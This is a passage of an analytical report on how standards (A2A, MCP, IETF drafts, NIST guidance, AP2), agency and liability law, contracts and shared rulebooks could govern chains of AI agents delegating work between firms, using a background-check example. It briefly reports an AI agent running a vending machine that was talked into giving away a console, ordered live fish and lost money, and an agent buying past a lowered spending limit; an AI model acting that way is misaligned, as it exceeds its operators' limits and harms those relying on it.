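The employer, the screening firm and the verification firm can enforce limits on C only if their software uses the same formats and interprets them the same way. Companies that have never dealt with each other usually do this by following a published standard. For example, EMVCo, which the card networks own, publishes the specification for chip cards. Many manufacturers build cards and terminals to it, and laboratories test them. A shop in Lisbon can therefore accept a card from a bank in Osaka that it has never heard of.

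An established standard for delegation between organisations should meet similar conditions:

- A recognised body has published a stable text.
- Several developers have implemented it independently.
- Developers can test whether an implementation conforms.
- Unrelated organisations use it with each other.

The text also has to cover delegation itself, including what authority passes to the recipient, whether the recipient may pass it on, and how it ends. A standard for sending the message "please check these degrees" could meet all four conditions without covering any of this.

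### Agent2Agent: handing over a task

The closest candidate for a standard on delegation between organisations is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common way for agents to find each other, hand over tasks and return results. Google launched it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the first stable version came out in March 2026, and the project moved in August to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is meant for agents that have no access to each other's internal workings, which suits firms that want to keep their methods private.

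If the verification firm used A2A, it would publish an agent card for C, a file that lists C's skills, the permissions each one requires and how to reach C. The firm can sign the card so that B can check which domain it came from. When B sends a request, C opens a task, gives it a reference number and reports on its progress. B can look up the task or ask to cancel it, and C must check each time that B has the right to do so.

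AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes what the protocol covers and what it leaves out. AGNTCY is an open-source project that offers an identity service to fill some of these gaps, so it has a reason to emphasise them. However, the paper quotes the specification for its main points.

The most useful feature for a delegation chain is a task status that means "authorisation required". Suppose a university releases a degree record only with the applicant's consent. C stops and sets its task to this status. B can't give consent either, so it sets its own task with A to the same status, and the request reaches the recruitment manager, who can ask the applicant. B also knows why C stopped, so it has no reason to send the applicant's data to another verification agent.

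The A2A specification does not define what the manager's approval permits. A working draft explicitly leaves open the scope and format of the permission, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it. C cannot assume that the approval covers later messages about the same task. The agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension to the protocol has to supply these rules. The screening firm's developer could treat an approval as valid for one applicant while the verification firm's developer treats it as valid for all 200, and both would comply with A2A.

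A2A messages also have no field that names the skill the sender wants, so C has to infer it from the text. If B writes "please confirm these degrees and look into anything odd", a language model has to decide what that includes before any software can compare it with B's permissions. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which B declares the operation in a fixed field. The declaration could only narrow what B may ask for, because otherwise B could gain authority by claiming it. As of August 2026, nobody had registered such an extension.

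A2A handles records and cancellation separately for each delegation. The agent that receives a task assigns its ID, so if agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, the two tasks have different IDs. A can cancel its task with B, but A2A gives it no right to see or cancel B's task with C.

AGNTCY has sketched the missing permission as a signed object that lists the person who approved the action, the agents in the chain, the task, the permitted action and an expiry time. C could use it to check the recruitment manager's approval without relying on B's word. AGNTCY presents it as an illustration and does not issue such permissions yet.

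### The Model Context Protocol: reaching a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. The verification firm could use it to offer C as a tool for B to call. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, though the figure does not measure how many organisations use MCP with each other.

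MCP has firmer rules than A2A on access tokens. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server must accept only tokens issued specifically for its use. If C ran as an MCP server, it would have to reject the token that B uses to access the employer's files. This rule improves security, because a token stolen at one firm cannot be used at another. But B would then need a separate token for C, and whoever runs the server that issues it would decide whether the token mentions the employer. The implementation of that server is outside the scope of the Model Context Protocol (2026).

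The July 2026 version tightened several of these rules. For example, an agent's software must check which server sent an authorisation response if the response identifies one, and it may not reuse one server's credentials with another. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists six such refinements and describes them as clarifying existing practice without adding new concepts. The revision also removed sessions from the protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to connect several calls now issues its own reference for them, so a chain of firms would still need to agree on a shared reference.

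Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening*, a security vendor's blog post, lists agent identity, delegation and audit among the things the MCP specification still does not cover. MCP is a good way for B to reach C, but C therefore cannot use it to check whether the employer agreed to B's request.

### What the IETF has finished and what it is drafting

Much of the remaining technical work is at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic standards. Anyone can submit a proposal there, called an Internet-Draft. It expires after six months unless its authors renew it or the IETF takes it further.

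RFC 8693, an IETF standard published in 2020, already provides a way to record delegation. It describes how software can exchange one OAuth token for another, which can list the agent now acting and the agents before it. C could then see that B was acting and that A had come earlier. But under the standard, the earlier agents are listed for information only. C is supposed to decide on access from the token's main contents and the current agent, so it would not check whether A had the authority it passed to B.

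Other work deals with identity. With OAuth, someone at the screening firm normally has to register B with the verification firm's authorisation server before B can ask for access. AGNTCY points out that each agent needs a separate registration with each partner. If 20 screening firms each run three agents and use ten verification firms, they need 20 × 3 × 10 = 600 registrations. Under an IETF draft called Client ID Metadata Documents, each agent would instead identify itself by a web address where its firm publishes the agent's details and public keys, so the same firms would need only 60 pages. MCP already recommends this method where no registration exists, although the IETF has not finished the draft.

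As of October 2026, the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group was still developing a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the method as cryptographic authentication. A university could use the method to tell C's queries from an impostor's, but the signature would not show whether the applicant or the employer had approved the query.

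Several drafts address how authority passes from one organisation's systems to another's. The Identity Assertion Authorization Grant lets one application access another through a login provider that both trust. This works well when one company uses both applications, but the screening and verification firms may not share a provider. Transaction Tokens carry details of the original request along a series of calls, though AGNTCY notes that they do so inside a single trust domain. Another draft, on sharing authorisation information between domains, is specifically for agents.

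Individual authors have proposed more complete systems:

- Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization*, combine OAuth with WIMSE, an IETF design for identifying software, and define no new protocol.
- *AAP* (2026) adds a signed statement for delegation between agents, mutual trust between the authorities that issue tokens in different organisations, and a time limit within which a withdrawal must reach all of them.
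- *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), a different proposal with the same abbreviation, adds optional fields for the depth of a delegation chain and for actions that need a person's approval. It leaves enforcement to the systems that receive the token.
- Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, describes four ways for an agent to get access, including one that involves four parties. Its August version did not yet name a working group.

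Of these, the *AAP* proposal with the time limit on withdrawals seems closest to what the recruiting chain needs. If the recruitment manager withdrew A's authority, the verification firm would have to learn of it within a known period. But a draft can include such a duty even if no firm has accepted it.

### Credentials and permission checks

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises web technologies, has finished some useful components. Its Verifiable Credentials standard, updated in 2025, defines a format for signed statements such as "this agent belongs to the screening firm", and a companion standard lets the issuer mark a credential as revoked. AGNTCY's identity service puts an agent's card inside such a credential so that a stranger can check who published it. AGNTCY cautions that this shows only where the card came from, and that trusting the issuer is a separate decision.

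The OpenID Foundation, an industry body for digital identity, publishes the OpenID Connect login standard. The foundation's Authorization API lets software query a separate rule system about whether to allow an action. Its Shared Signals Framework, finished in 2025, lets one organisation tell another that a login or credential is no longer valid. The screening firm could use this framework to warn the verification firm about B, but the verification firm would still decide whether to stop the work.

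The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in a March 2026 reply that the identity infrastructure agents depend on is "still maturing in its use and deployment". A white paper on agent identity (lead editor South) lists delegated authority among the complex long-term questions.

Flanagan also includes the ITU's standards arm among the organisations working on AI. Its recommendation of decentralised identity for agents only advises others on what to standardise and gives B and C no format to use.

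### Proving that a customer agreed to a purchase

In the car-buying example, the buyer's assistant could hire an inspection firm's agent and let it spend up to $150. The garage would want evidence that the buyer had agreed before accepting payment. People often share their own passwords with agents for such purchases, so the seller cannot tell the agent from the customer.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one attempt to provide this evidence. In Google's September 2025 design, the customer signs a "mandate". A customer who is present approves the exact basket and price. For a later purchase, the customer signs conditions in advance, such as the type of product, the maximum price and an expiry date. The seller and the payment company can check the mandate and keep it in case of a dispute. In August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation reported that Google Cloud and PayPal were combining AP2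 with A2A, so that shopping agents and merchants' agents could discuss products and prices through A2A and authorise payment through AP2.

Card networks have been developing their own methods. Mastercard has Agent Pay, and in October 2025 Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which agents sign their requests so that merchants can recognise them.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is looking at how to give agents credentials tied to a user's identity. NIST's *Back to the Future* reported in August 2026 that this work was still in its early phases. If it succeeds, the buyer could approve the inspection with a fingerprint on a phone, and the agent could prove the approval came from the buyer without holding the buyer's password.

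Payments are easier to standardise than most delegated work because a sum of money, a seller and an expiry date have fairly clear meanings. But consent to pay doesn't settle many of the other terms of a delegation. A mandate for $2,000 would show that the employer had approved the budget for background checks, but not whether B could send applicants' dates of birth to C.

### What NIST has done so far

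NIST has tried to coordinate some of this work. Its February 2026 *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three aims: to support industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, to encourage open-source protocols for agents, and to fund or conduct research on agents' security and identity. NIST promised guidelines and other publications, but the announcement did not contain a standard.

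The same month, Booth and colleagues published NIST's concept paper on agent identity and invited comments until 2 April. They asked how to handle agents that act on someone else's behalf, how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how to link its actions to a person's approval so that nobody could later deny the connection. All three questions come up when B contacts C. However, the paper focuses on enterprises, and its proposed use cases are office work, security and software development. NIST plans to test commercially available products in its laboratory and produce a practice guide based on them.

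NIST's August post, which draws on the public comments, recommends separate credentials for each agent and short-lived tokens tied to the agent that received them. Like Reid and colleagues, NIST considers existing standards a good basis for this inside companies. It acknowledges that the problem is harder for consumers' agents, because the receiving company has little or no control over the agent's identity. The verification firm is in much the same position with B. NIST also warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" without thinking. This could happen to the recruitment manager if every agent in a chain can send requests up to them.

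On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. They address the theft and exposure of tokens, not whether B's token should let it bring in C. On 27 October, NIST published a second post in its series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The guidance it issued with other agencies in October, on agents that exceed their instructions, is also voluntary. NIST began by asking about delegation and has since published general advice on identity, but its practice guide is still to come.

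### How the efforts compare

The table shows what each effort offers a chain of agents from different firms. A dash means the effort has no known rule on that point.

| | Identity | Scope of authority | Sub-delegation | Withdrawal | Joint records | Liability and disputes | Power to halt | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A2A** | Signed agent cards | Skills list required permissions | Approval requests pass up the chain | Left open | Separate task number at each link | – | Own task only | Stable since March 2026 |
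| **MCP** | Web address or registration | OAuth permissions | – | Left to token issuer | – | – | Own request only | Revised July 2026 |
| **OAuth token exchange (IETF)** | Current and earlier agents | OAuth permissions | Recorded, for information only | – | – | – | – | Finished in 2020 |
| **Web Bot Auth (IETF)** | Automated visitors to websites | – | – | – | – | – | – | In development |
| **IETF authorisation drafts** | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed in *AAP* | – | – | – | Drafts |
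| **W3C** | Signed credentials | Credentials can state permissions | – | Issuer can revoke credentials | – | – | – | Credential standards finished |
| **OpenID Foundation** | Logins | Interface for permission checks | – | Alerts between organisations | – | – | – | Components finished |
| **ITU** | Decentralised identity recommended | – | – | – | – | – | – | Advice on future standards |
| **FIDO Alliance** | Agent credentials tied to a user | – | – | – | – | – | – | Early work |
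| **AP2** | Signed customer consent | Purchase, price and expiry | – | Expiry date | Signed mandates | Evidence for disputes | – | Published, with extensions under way |
| **NIST** | Advice | Advice | Open question | Advice on expiry | Open question | – | – | Token guidelines final; practice guide planned |

### Is there really no established standard?

A2A comes close to being an established standard for passing tasks. It has a stable text, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon support it on their cloud platforms. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that more than 150 organisations support the project, but it does not show how many firms' agents exchange work. Developers have also begun to take conformity seriously. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Beta1 Released* calls conformity the central focus of the first Java kit that fully matches version 1.0.

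Some unrelated companies are using A2A with each other too. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, can pass long-running tasks to agents inside apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers, so that a user can ask the assistant to send a message or start a call. This is closer to delegation than most of the purchases and negotiations between firms, because one company's agent gives another company's software a job. It is also an easy case, because the same person uses the assistant and WeChat, and WeChat can do the job without passing it to a third company. The foundation has an interest in promoting A2A, and it gives no figures on how often these connections fail.

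Standards for sending tasks between organisations exist or soon will. The claim that no standard exists is much stronger for delegating authority. None of the finished texts in the table covers all three of scope of authority, sub-delegation and withdrawal, and A2A explicitly leaves much of this to others. An ISO framework might not arrive until late 2029. A private platform such as Sber's may already have its own rules on these points, but they would bind only its participants.

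Kasselman and colleagues' approach suggests that firms may not need a new standard for delegation, because they can combine existing ones. The screening and verification firms could use A2A for messages, OAuth for permissions and Shared Signals for withdrawals. This may be the best choice for two firms with a long-term contract, but they would have to agree how the parts fit together. If the screening firm put the six-day limit in a token and the verification firm's software looked for it in an A2A extension, C could keep working on day seven. A standard for delegation would settle such choices once for everybody.

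The claim is weakening fastest in payments. AP2 can express limited authority and prove consent, and the companies involved already have customers, merchants and procedures for disputed charges. A shared standard for buying through an agent could become established well before one for background checks. It might then spread to other work that firms can describe as a purchase with a price limit and a deadline. It would help less with conditions on data, which are hard to express as part of a payment.

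The number of competing proposals could delay a common standard. Two drafts, both called AAP, define different tokens, and industry groups also publish guidance, such as the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). Each additional format makes it more likely that two firms' systems cannot read each other's permissions.

Fragmentation may also be less severe than the number of proposals suggests. Flanagan finds less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than people might expect, because they often work on different problems. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, once a rival to A2A, merged into it in August 2025. Many of the proposals build on OAuth, which should make them easier to combine. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both A2A and MCP, so if it adopted an extension for delegated authority, the extension could reach many developers quickly. Such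 an extension could establish that C's permission had expired on day six, but the firms would still need to agree who pays for the checks C ran on day seven.

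## Can contracts, liability law or shared rulebooks govern the whole chain?

The screening firm and the verification firm can set out in their contract who pays if C keeps checking degrees after its permission expires, and they don't need a technical standard to do so. Builders, shippers and banks have used contracts to pass work down longer chains for generations, so a chain of AI agents might not need new rules.

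### The case that existing law is enough

US law has long allowed software to make binding contracts. Under the U.S. Congress' *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000), a contract cannot lose its legal effect solely because an "electronic agent" helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The Act's definition of the term, which OpenJurist reproduces, covers a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing it at the time. That description fits A and B well, though Congress presumably had much simpler software in mind. State law is more explicit. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or the terms they reached. Nearly every other state has adopted the same uniform rule.

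The UN's trade law commission has drafted similar rules that other countries can copy into their own legislation, the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025). It treats automated systems as tools with no will of their own. If the parties have agreed how to attribute an agent's actions, their agreement applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, and that party cannot disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected. A company also cannot escape a legal duty solely because it used an automated system.

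The law on passing work further down a chain is much older. In law, an agent is a person or company that represents someone else in dealings with third parties, as in the California text in Justia's *Article 1. Definition Of Agency* (2010). The legal agents in the recruiting example, if there are any, are therefore the firms and not A, B and C. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 2349* lists the only four cases in which an agent may delegate its powers, provided that the principal has not forbidden it:

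- The act is purely mechanical.
- The agent cannot do it, but the sub-agent lawfully can.
- Local custom allows such delegation.
- The principal has specially authorised it.

Looking up a degree is nearly mechanical, and screening firms commonly buy such checks from specialists. Agency law may therefore already settle whether the screening firm can bring in the verification firm, a question the A2A protocol leaves open. An employer that dislikes the result can forbid the delegation.

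Under California's code, anyone who acts as an agent also warrants that they have the authority they claim, according to Justia's *Article 4. Obligations Of Agents To Third Persons* (2007). If the screening firm wrongly told the verification firm that the employer had approved the job, the verification firm could claim against the screening firm. Apparent authority can also bind a principal. Justia's *Article 3. Mutual Obligations Of Principals And Third Persons* (2010) gives the principal the rights and liabilities from whatever an agent does within its "actual or ostensible authority". In the server purchase that Reid and colleagues describe, the agent relied on a spending limit that its company had already lowered, and the seller could use similar reasoning to hold the company to the deal.

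Some legal scholars think liability law can adapt as well. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) propose judging AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and holding the people and companies behind it responsible. A court would then not need to establish what C intended.

### Does it help the rejected applicant?

These rules work well between two firms with a contract, but they are harder to apply to the graduate whom A rejected because C found no degree under her current surname.

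The employer can claim against the screening firm if the checks fell short of what the firm's contract promised. A claim against the verification firm would be much weaker. The screening firm buys degree checks in its own name, so a court might see it as an independent contractor rather than the employer's agent. The employer would then have no contract with the verification firm, and US courts often reject negligence claims between strangers over purely financial losses.

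If a court did treat the screening firm as an agent, the result would depend on whether the employer had authorised the sub-delegation. If it had not, the employer "has no connection with" the verification firm, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 2350*. If it had, the verification firm represents the employer just as the screening firm does, and the screening firm is not responsible to third parties for the verification firm's acts, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Consenting to the sub-delegation could therefore tie the employer more closely to the verification firm's mistakes. The employer might not gain a matching claim against the verification firm, because Counsel Stack's *California § 2022* provides that a mere agent of an agent is not responsible "as such" to the first principal.

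The applicant has no contract with the screening firm or the verification firm, but US law still protects her. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, an employer must give an applicant a copy of a background report before rejecting her because of it. She can dispute the report with the firm that produced it, which usually has 30 days to reinvestigate. She can also sue if that firm did not follow reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible. These rights are a strong point in favour of existing law, because Congress created them without AI agents in mind. But the Act covers only reports about consumers, so it would not help a supplier that lost an order because one agent misread another agent's report on its factory.

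To win damages, she may also have to show who was at fault, which even complete logs might not settle. Each firm can argue that its agent did what the contract required.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the burden of proof in such cases. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. California's Supreme Court required them to explain what had happened. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly and one of them hit the plaintiff, so the same court made each hunter prove that he had not hit him. The applicant is in much the same position as the patient, because the firms hold all the evidence. But both cases involved physical injury, and it is uncertain whether a court would extend these rulings to a lost interview.

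The UNCITRAL Model Law does not fill this gap. It attributes an agent's output to a person, but other law determines who is liable. It also does not cover the relationship between a company that uses an automated system and the firm that supplies it as a service.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt argues more broadly that the traditional ways principals control agents, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work well on software that makes opaque decisions at great speed. The threat of a lawsuit can still influence the verification firm, but the firm can respond only to problems it knows about, and nobody had told it that C was failing people who had changed their names.

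### What contract terms can repair

The law professors Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted contract clauses for companies whose agents deal with each other. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* offers these clauses as a quicker remedy than legislation. It is a May 2026 working draft for a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL, and the institute has not yet adopted it. Companies could put the clauses in a framework agreement, which the draft describes as a "private rulebook" for later deals, or a platform could put them in its terms for users.

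Under these clauses, the parties decide which automated systems are eligible by listing specific systems, setting technical or functional requirements, or allowing any suitable system. Each party promises to configure its system as the contract requires, and neither can challenge a deal solely because no person supervised it. If a party uses an ineligible system, one version of the clause binds that party to the system's actions and makes it compensate the other side for losses. The employer could adapt this version to make the screening firm pay for losses if it brought in an unlisted verification agent.

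The clause on unexpected outcomes is the hardest to write. Gardhouse and colleagues recount a test in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. If the contract with the fish seller had limited the agent to snacks and drinks, then under one of the draft's options the order would be an unexpected outcome and would not bind the machine's operator.

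Without such a clause, an optional article of UNCITRAL's Model Law would release the operator in narrower circumstances. It would apply only if the operator could not reasonably have expected the order and the seller knew, or had reason to know, that the operator did not expect it. A fish seller might have had no reason to know this, but an employee who talked the machine into giving away a games console probably would.

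C's mistake about the surname, by contrast, would probably not count as unexpected under any of the draft's three definitions, because C stayed within its parameters and the firms could reasonably have expected some applicants to have changed their names. The clauses help with bizarre orders, but the firms need other terms for ordinary errors.

They could add several:

- **Direct rights.** The contract between the screening and verification firms can give the employer the right to halt C's work on its applicants and inspect the records.
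- **Evidence.** Every firm keeps its logs for an agreed period under a shared reference number. If a log is missing, the firm that should have kept it bears the loss.
- **Responsibility without proof of fault.** The screening firm answers to the employer for C's errors as if they were its own, then recovers what it can from the verification firm.

These terms would settle many of the questions that the frameworks and technical standards leave open, but they can still leave the employer with most of a large loss. Suppliers often cap their liability at the fees they receive. If the employer paid the applicant $50,000 to settle a claim, the screening firm would owe the employer $2,000 under such a cap and could recover $800 of that from the verification firm. The employer would lose $48,000, the screening firm $1,200 and the verification firm $800, whoever made the mistake. The employer can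 ask for a higher cap, but a firm that earns $4 per applicant is unlikely to accept a $50,000 risk on each one without insurance or a much higher price.

Contracts also bind only the parties who sign them. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner note that their attribution clause does not affect third parties, so it cannot take away the applicant's rights. The firms could choose to give her new ones, but she takes no part in negotiating the contract. No clause can retrieve a date of birth that another company has already copied, or reveal that C is failing graduates of one university across dozens of customers.

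The number of contracts is a problem too. In a hypothetical market with 100 employers, 20 screening firms and 10 verification firms, any firm might deal with any other. That would take 2,000 agreements between employers and screening firms, and 200 between screening firms and verification firms. Giving every employer direct rights against every verification firm would take another 1,000, for a total of 3,200. A single set of rules would need only 130 signatures, one from each organisation.

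### What a shared rulebook adds

Reid and colleagues describe federated governance that combines an agreement between the organisations with shared infrastructure, each of which depends on the other. A rule that every agent must belong to an identifiable company has little effect if nobody can check identities, and the organisations still have to agree who should pay for a mistake, because an identity system cannot settle that.

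In the recruiting example, the agreement could define "verified" as a match on name or former name, date of birth, university and degree. The infrastructure would reject any request without a field for former names. Before joining, each firm would test its agent against the other firms' agents in a shared test environment. During real work, each firm would sign the records of what its own agent did. Reid and colleagues point out that a signature does not prove the action happened, but it stops the firm from later giving a different account.

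They also want the agreement to specify an authoritative way to resolve disputes. Without one, recovery can stall because each firm insists that its own agent acted correctly, as all three firms could here.

Competing firms can cooperate on something this specific. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Verification firms could similarly pool their rates of failed checks for each university without revealing their clients to each other. Detecting fraud helps every bank, but a verification firm might not want the others to see that it makes more mistakes.

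Companies may also find it natural to start with shared rules. According to UNCITRAL, countries negotiating the Model Law acknowledged that businesses were using automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk deals and for deals under agreed frameworks such as online platforms.

### Payment cards: rules with money behind them

When a customer pays by card, the customer's bank (the issuer) and the shop's bank (the acquirer) may never have dealt with each other, but both have accepted the rules of a network such as Visa or Mastercard. The networks write these rules and can change them. Banks owned both networks until Mastercard went public in 2006 and Visa in 2008.

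Card networks license banks, and the banks known as acquirers sign up merchants. An acquirer can use an intermediary, called a payment facilitator, to bring in small merchants, but it remains answerable to the network for the facilitator and every merchant it brings in, so a longer chain doesn't remove responsibility. Networks can fine or expel a bank that breaks the rules. An acquirer that drops a merchant for serious violations adds it to a Mastercard database that other acquirers consult, and the entry stays for five years.

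Card network rules often assign a loss regardless of who was careless. Since October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card used in a US shop has usually fallen on whichever side had not adopted chip technology, which gave shops a strong reason to buy new terminals. If a bank fails to pay what it owes in the daily settlement, Visa covers the other banks' losses.

A customer who disputes a charge complains to the issuer, which can reverse the payment through a chargeback. Issuers usually have about 120 days to start one. The shop can respond with evidence, such as a signed delivery note. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides, and the losing side pays a fee.

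### Civil aviation: rules with governments behind them

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency whose 193 member states work under the Chicago Convention of 1944. The states elect a Council, which adopts minimum standards for matters such as pilot licences and aircraft safety. A country that does not follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ.

Each country, rather than ICAO, licenses its own airlines, and other countries must recognise the certificates if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. ICAO audits how well countries supervise their airlines, but the real sanction comes from other governments, which can refuse entry. The EU, for example, has published a list of banned airlines since 2006.

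A separate treaty, the Montreal Convention of 1999, covers injuries to passengers on international flights. The airline pays proven damages up to roughly $200,000 per passenger, even if it was not at fault. It can avoid paying more than that by proving it was not negligent. The treaty also covers a form of delegation. When one airline sells the ticket and another operates the flight, the passenger can claim against either, and the two airlines settle the matter between themselves.

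After an air accident, the country where it happened leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can take part. The investigation aims to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Disputes between governments can take much longer. Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was destroyed over Ukraine in 2014. In 2022, Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia over the incident to ICAO's Council, which ruled against Russia in May 2025. Russia then appealed to the International Court of Justice.

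The table compares the two systems and suggests what a scheme for background checks could borrow.

| | Payment cards | Civil aviation | A possible scheme for background checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the rules** | The network | ICAO's Council of elected states | Employers, screening firms and verification firms together |
| **Who admits members** | The network licenses banks, which admit shops | Countries join by treaty and license airlines | The scheme admits screening firms, which answer for the verification firms they use |
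| **Who expels them** | The network expels banks; acquirers drop shops | Other countries ban unsafe airlines | The scheme, after a hearing |
| **Who pays for losses** | Whichever side the rules name | The airline, with a choice of two if one sold the ticket and another flew | The firm the applicant chooses, which recovers from the others |
| **How disputes end** | The network decides | ICAO's Council and the International Court of Justice for states; courts for passengers | Fixed time for evidence, then an arbitrator |

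The Montreal Convention's rule on shared flights seems especially useful for a delegation chain, because the applicant would not have to find out whether A, B or C had made the mistake. The firms could divide the cost afterwards in the way the card rules do. A firm that had not adopted the search for former names would pay, as a shop without a chip terminal does.

Card payments and aviation are imperfect precedents for governing AI agents. A chargeback returns money, but a corrected report on a job applicant may arrive after the employer has filled the job. Aviation regulators can ground an unsafe plane, and accidents are hard to hide. But anyone can start an AI agent on a rented server, its behaviour may change when the operator switches models, and its mistakes can go unnoticed for months. Card payments are also nearly identical, while delegated work ranges from degree checks to contract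 negotiations, so a rulebook for one kind of work is more realistic than one for all agents.

### Extending ISO/IEC 42001

One way to create such rules is to extend the AI management standard that many firms may already use. ISO did something similar for privacy in 2019, when it published ISO/IEC 27701, which added privacy requirements to its information security standard. An extension for delegation could require a certified firm to name everyone who may approve a sub-delegation, keep logs under a shared reference number and test its agent with those of its main suppliers. It could also require auditors to compare the two sides' accounts of who is responsible for what.

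This approach is attractive because auditors, training and certificates already exist. A small verification firm could prepare for one audit instead of answering different questions from 20 customers.

The main objection is that enforcement is weak. The standard is voluntary, auditors check a firm only occasionally, and the firm pays them. If the verification firm ignored an order to halt C, the certification body could eventually withdraw the firm's certificate, but it could not stop C immediately or compensate anyone. Gardhouse and colleagues have a related concern that industry's large role in writing standards under the EU AI Act could weaken the limits on agents.

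Large employers could help enforce the extension by refusing to deal with uncertified firms and writing it into their contracts, so that breaking it would be a breach of contract. This is plausible where buyers are powerful and the chain is short, but less so for a university or a rejected applicant, who cannot threaten to take their business elsewhere. A new ISO standard can also take three years. An extension would be a reasonable way to prepare firms for joint governance, but a separate mechanism would have to decide disputes and pay for losses.

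### Rules from a platform or an industry scheme

A marketplace can make its rules a condition of entry and enforce them in software. It can block an unregistered agent, hold a payment until the buyer accepts the work, or suspend every agent involved in a suspicious pattern. It can also revise a rule within weeks of a failure. For a chain of jobs worth a few dollars each, a marketplace is probably the only arrangement cheap enough to give every participant a working dispute process.

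The objection is that the platform's operator gains market power. Once most employers and screening firms use one platform, a verification firm would find it hard to leave, and may lose the reputation it has built there if it does. The operator can then raise its fees, favour its own agents or expel a rival. Payment cards show that the concern is realistic. Since 2015, the EU has capped the fees that issuers receive on consumer card payments at 0.2% for debit and 0.3% for credit. In September 2024, the US Department of Justice sued Visa, alleging that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in debit cards.

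Better design can reduce the danger. Members could elect the body that writes the rules, an outside arbitrator could hear appeals against expulsion, and firms could take their identity credentials and performance records to another platform. Open protocols such as A2A would make it easier to use several platforms at once. Governments can also regulate a scheme without taking it over, as the EU did by capping fees.

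But if competing verification firms run the scheme themselves, they might use their meetings to fix prices, so competition authorities would need to watch them. The firms may also write rules that suit themselves at the applicants' expense. A scheme that gave applicants and universities a vote would be fairer, though some firms might then prefer a platform that did not.

### A role for a public body

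A public body could require firms to follow rules they would not adopt voluntarily, and it could protect people who are not party to the contracts. It could do this in two quite different ways.

The milder option is to pool information about the failures that firms are reluctant to disclose. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others since 1976 on behalf of the US aviation regulator, which generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. If several employers reported failed checks for one university, a similar service for agents could warn every verification firm without publishing who had made the mistakes.

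The stronger option is a law that sets duties. It could require every agent that deals with outsiders to identify a responsible company, make that company keep records, and let an injured person claim against any firm in the chain. It could also protect operators from legal claims when they stop agents in an emergency. Reid and colleagues note that it is unclear what would protect an operator from claims over the interruption if it halted agents across several platforms.

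Such a body would probably be slow. UNCITRAL began exploratory work in 2018 and adopted the Model Law in 2024, and each country still has to decide whether to enact it. The body may also struggle to find capable staff. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that supervising agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments currently struggle to provide. They also doubt that occasional inspections would enable regulators to oversee agents and intervene when necessary.

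Congress's 2000 rule on contracts made by electronic agents still fits today's agents because it specifies a legal result rather than a technology. A duty to identify the responsible company could last as long, but a law requiring a particular token format might be out of date before it took effect. Voluntary reporting could also begin well before a legislature agreed on new duties. Speed matters more for an order to stop C than for a right to compensation, and a platform or the verification firm can stop C much faster than a government can.

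The approaches therefore suit different jobs. Management standards can prepare each firm, schemes can handle daily disputes and emergency stops, and governments can protect outsiders and limit the schemes' power. Card payments combine all three, with security standards for merchants, network rules, and laws that limit customers' fraud losses. But that combination took decades to develop and covers a much simpler transaction.

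### When agents share no rules

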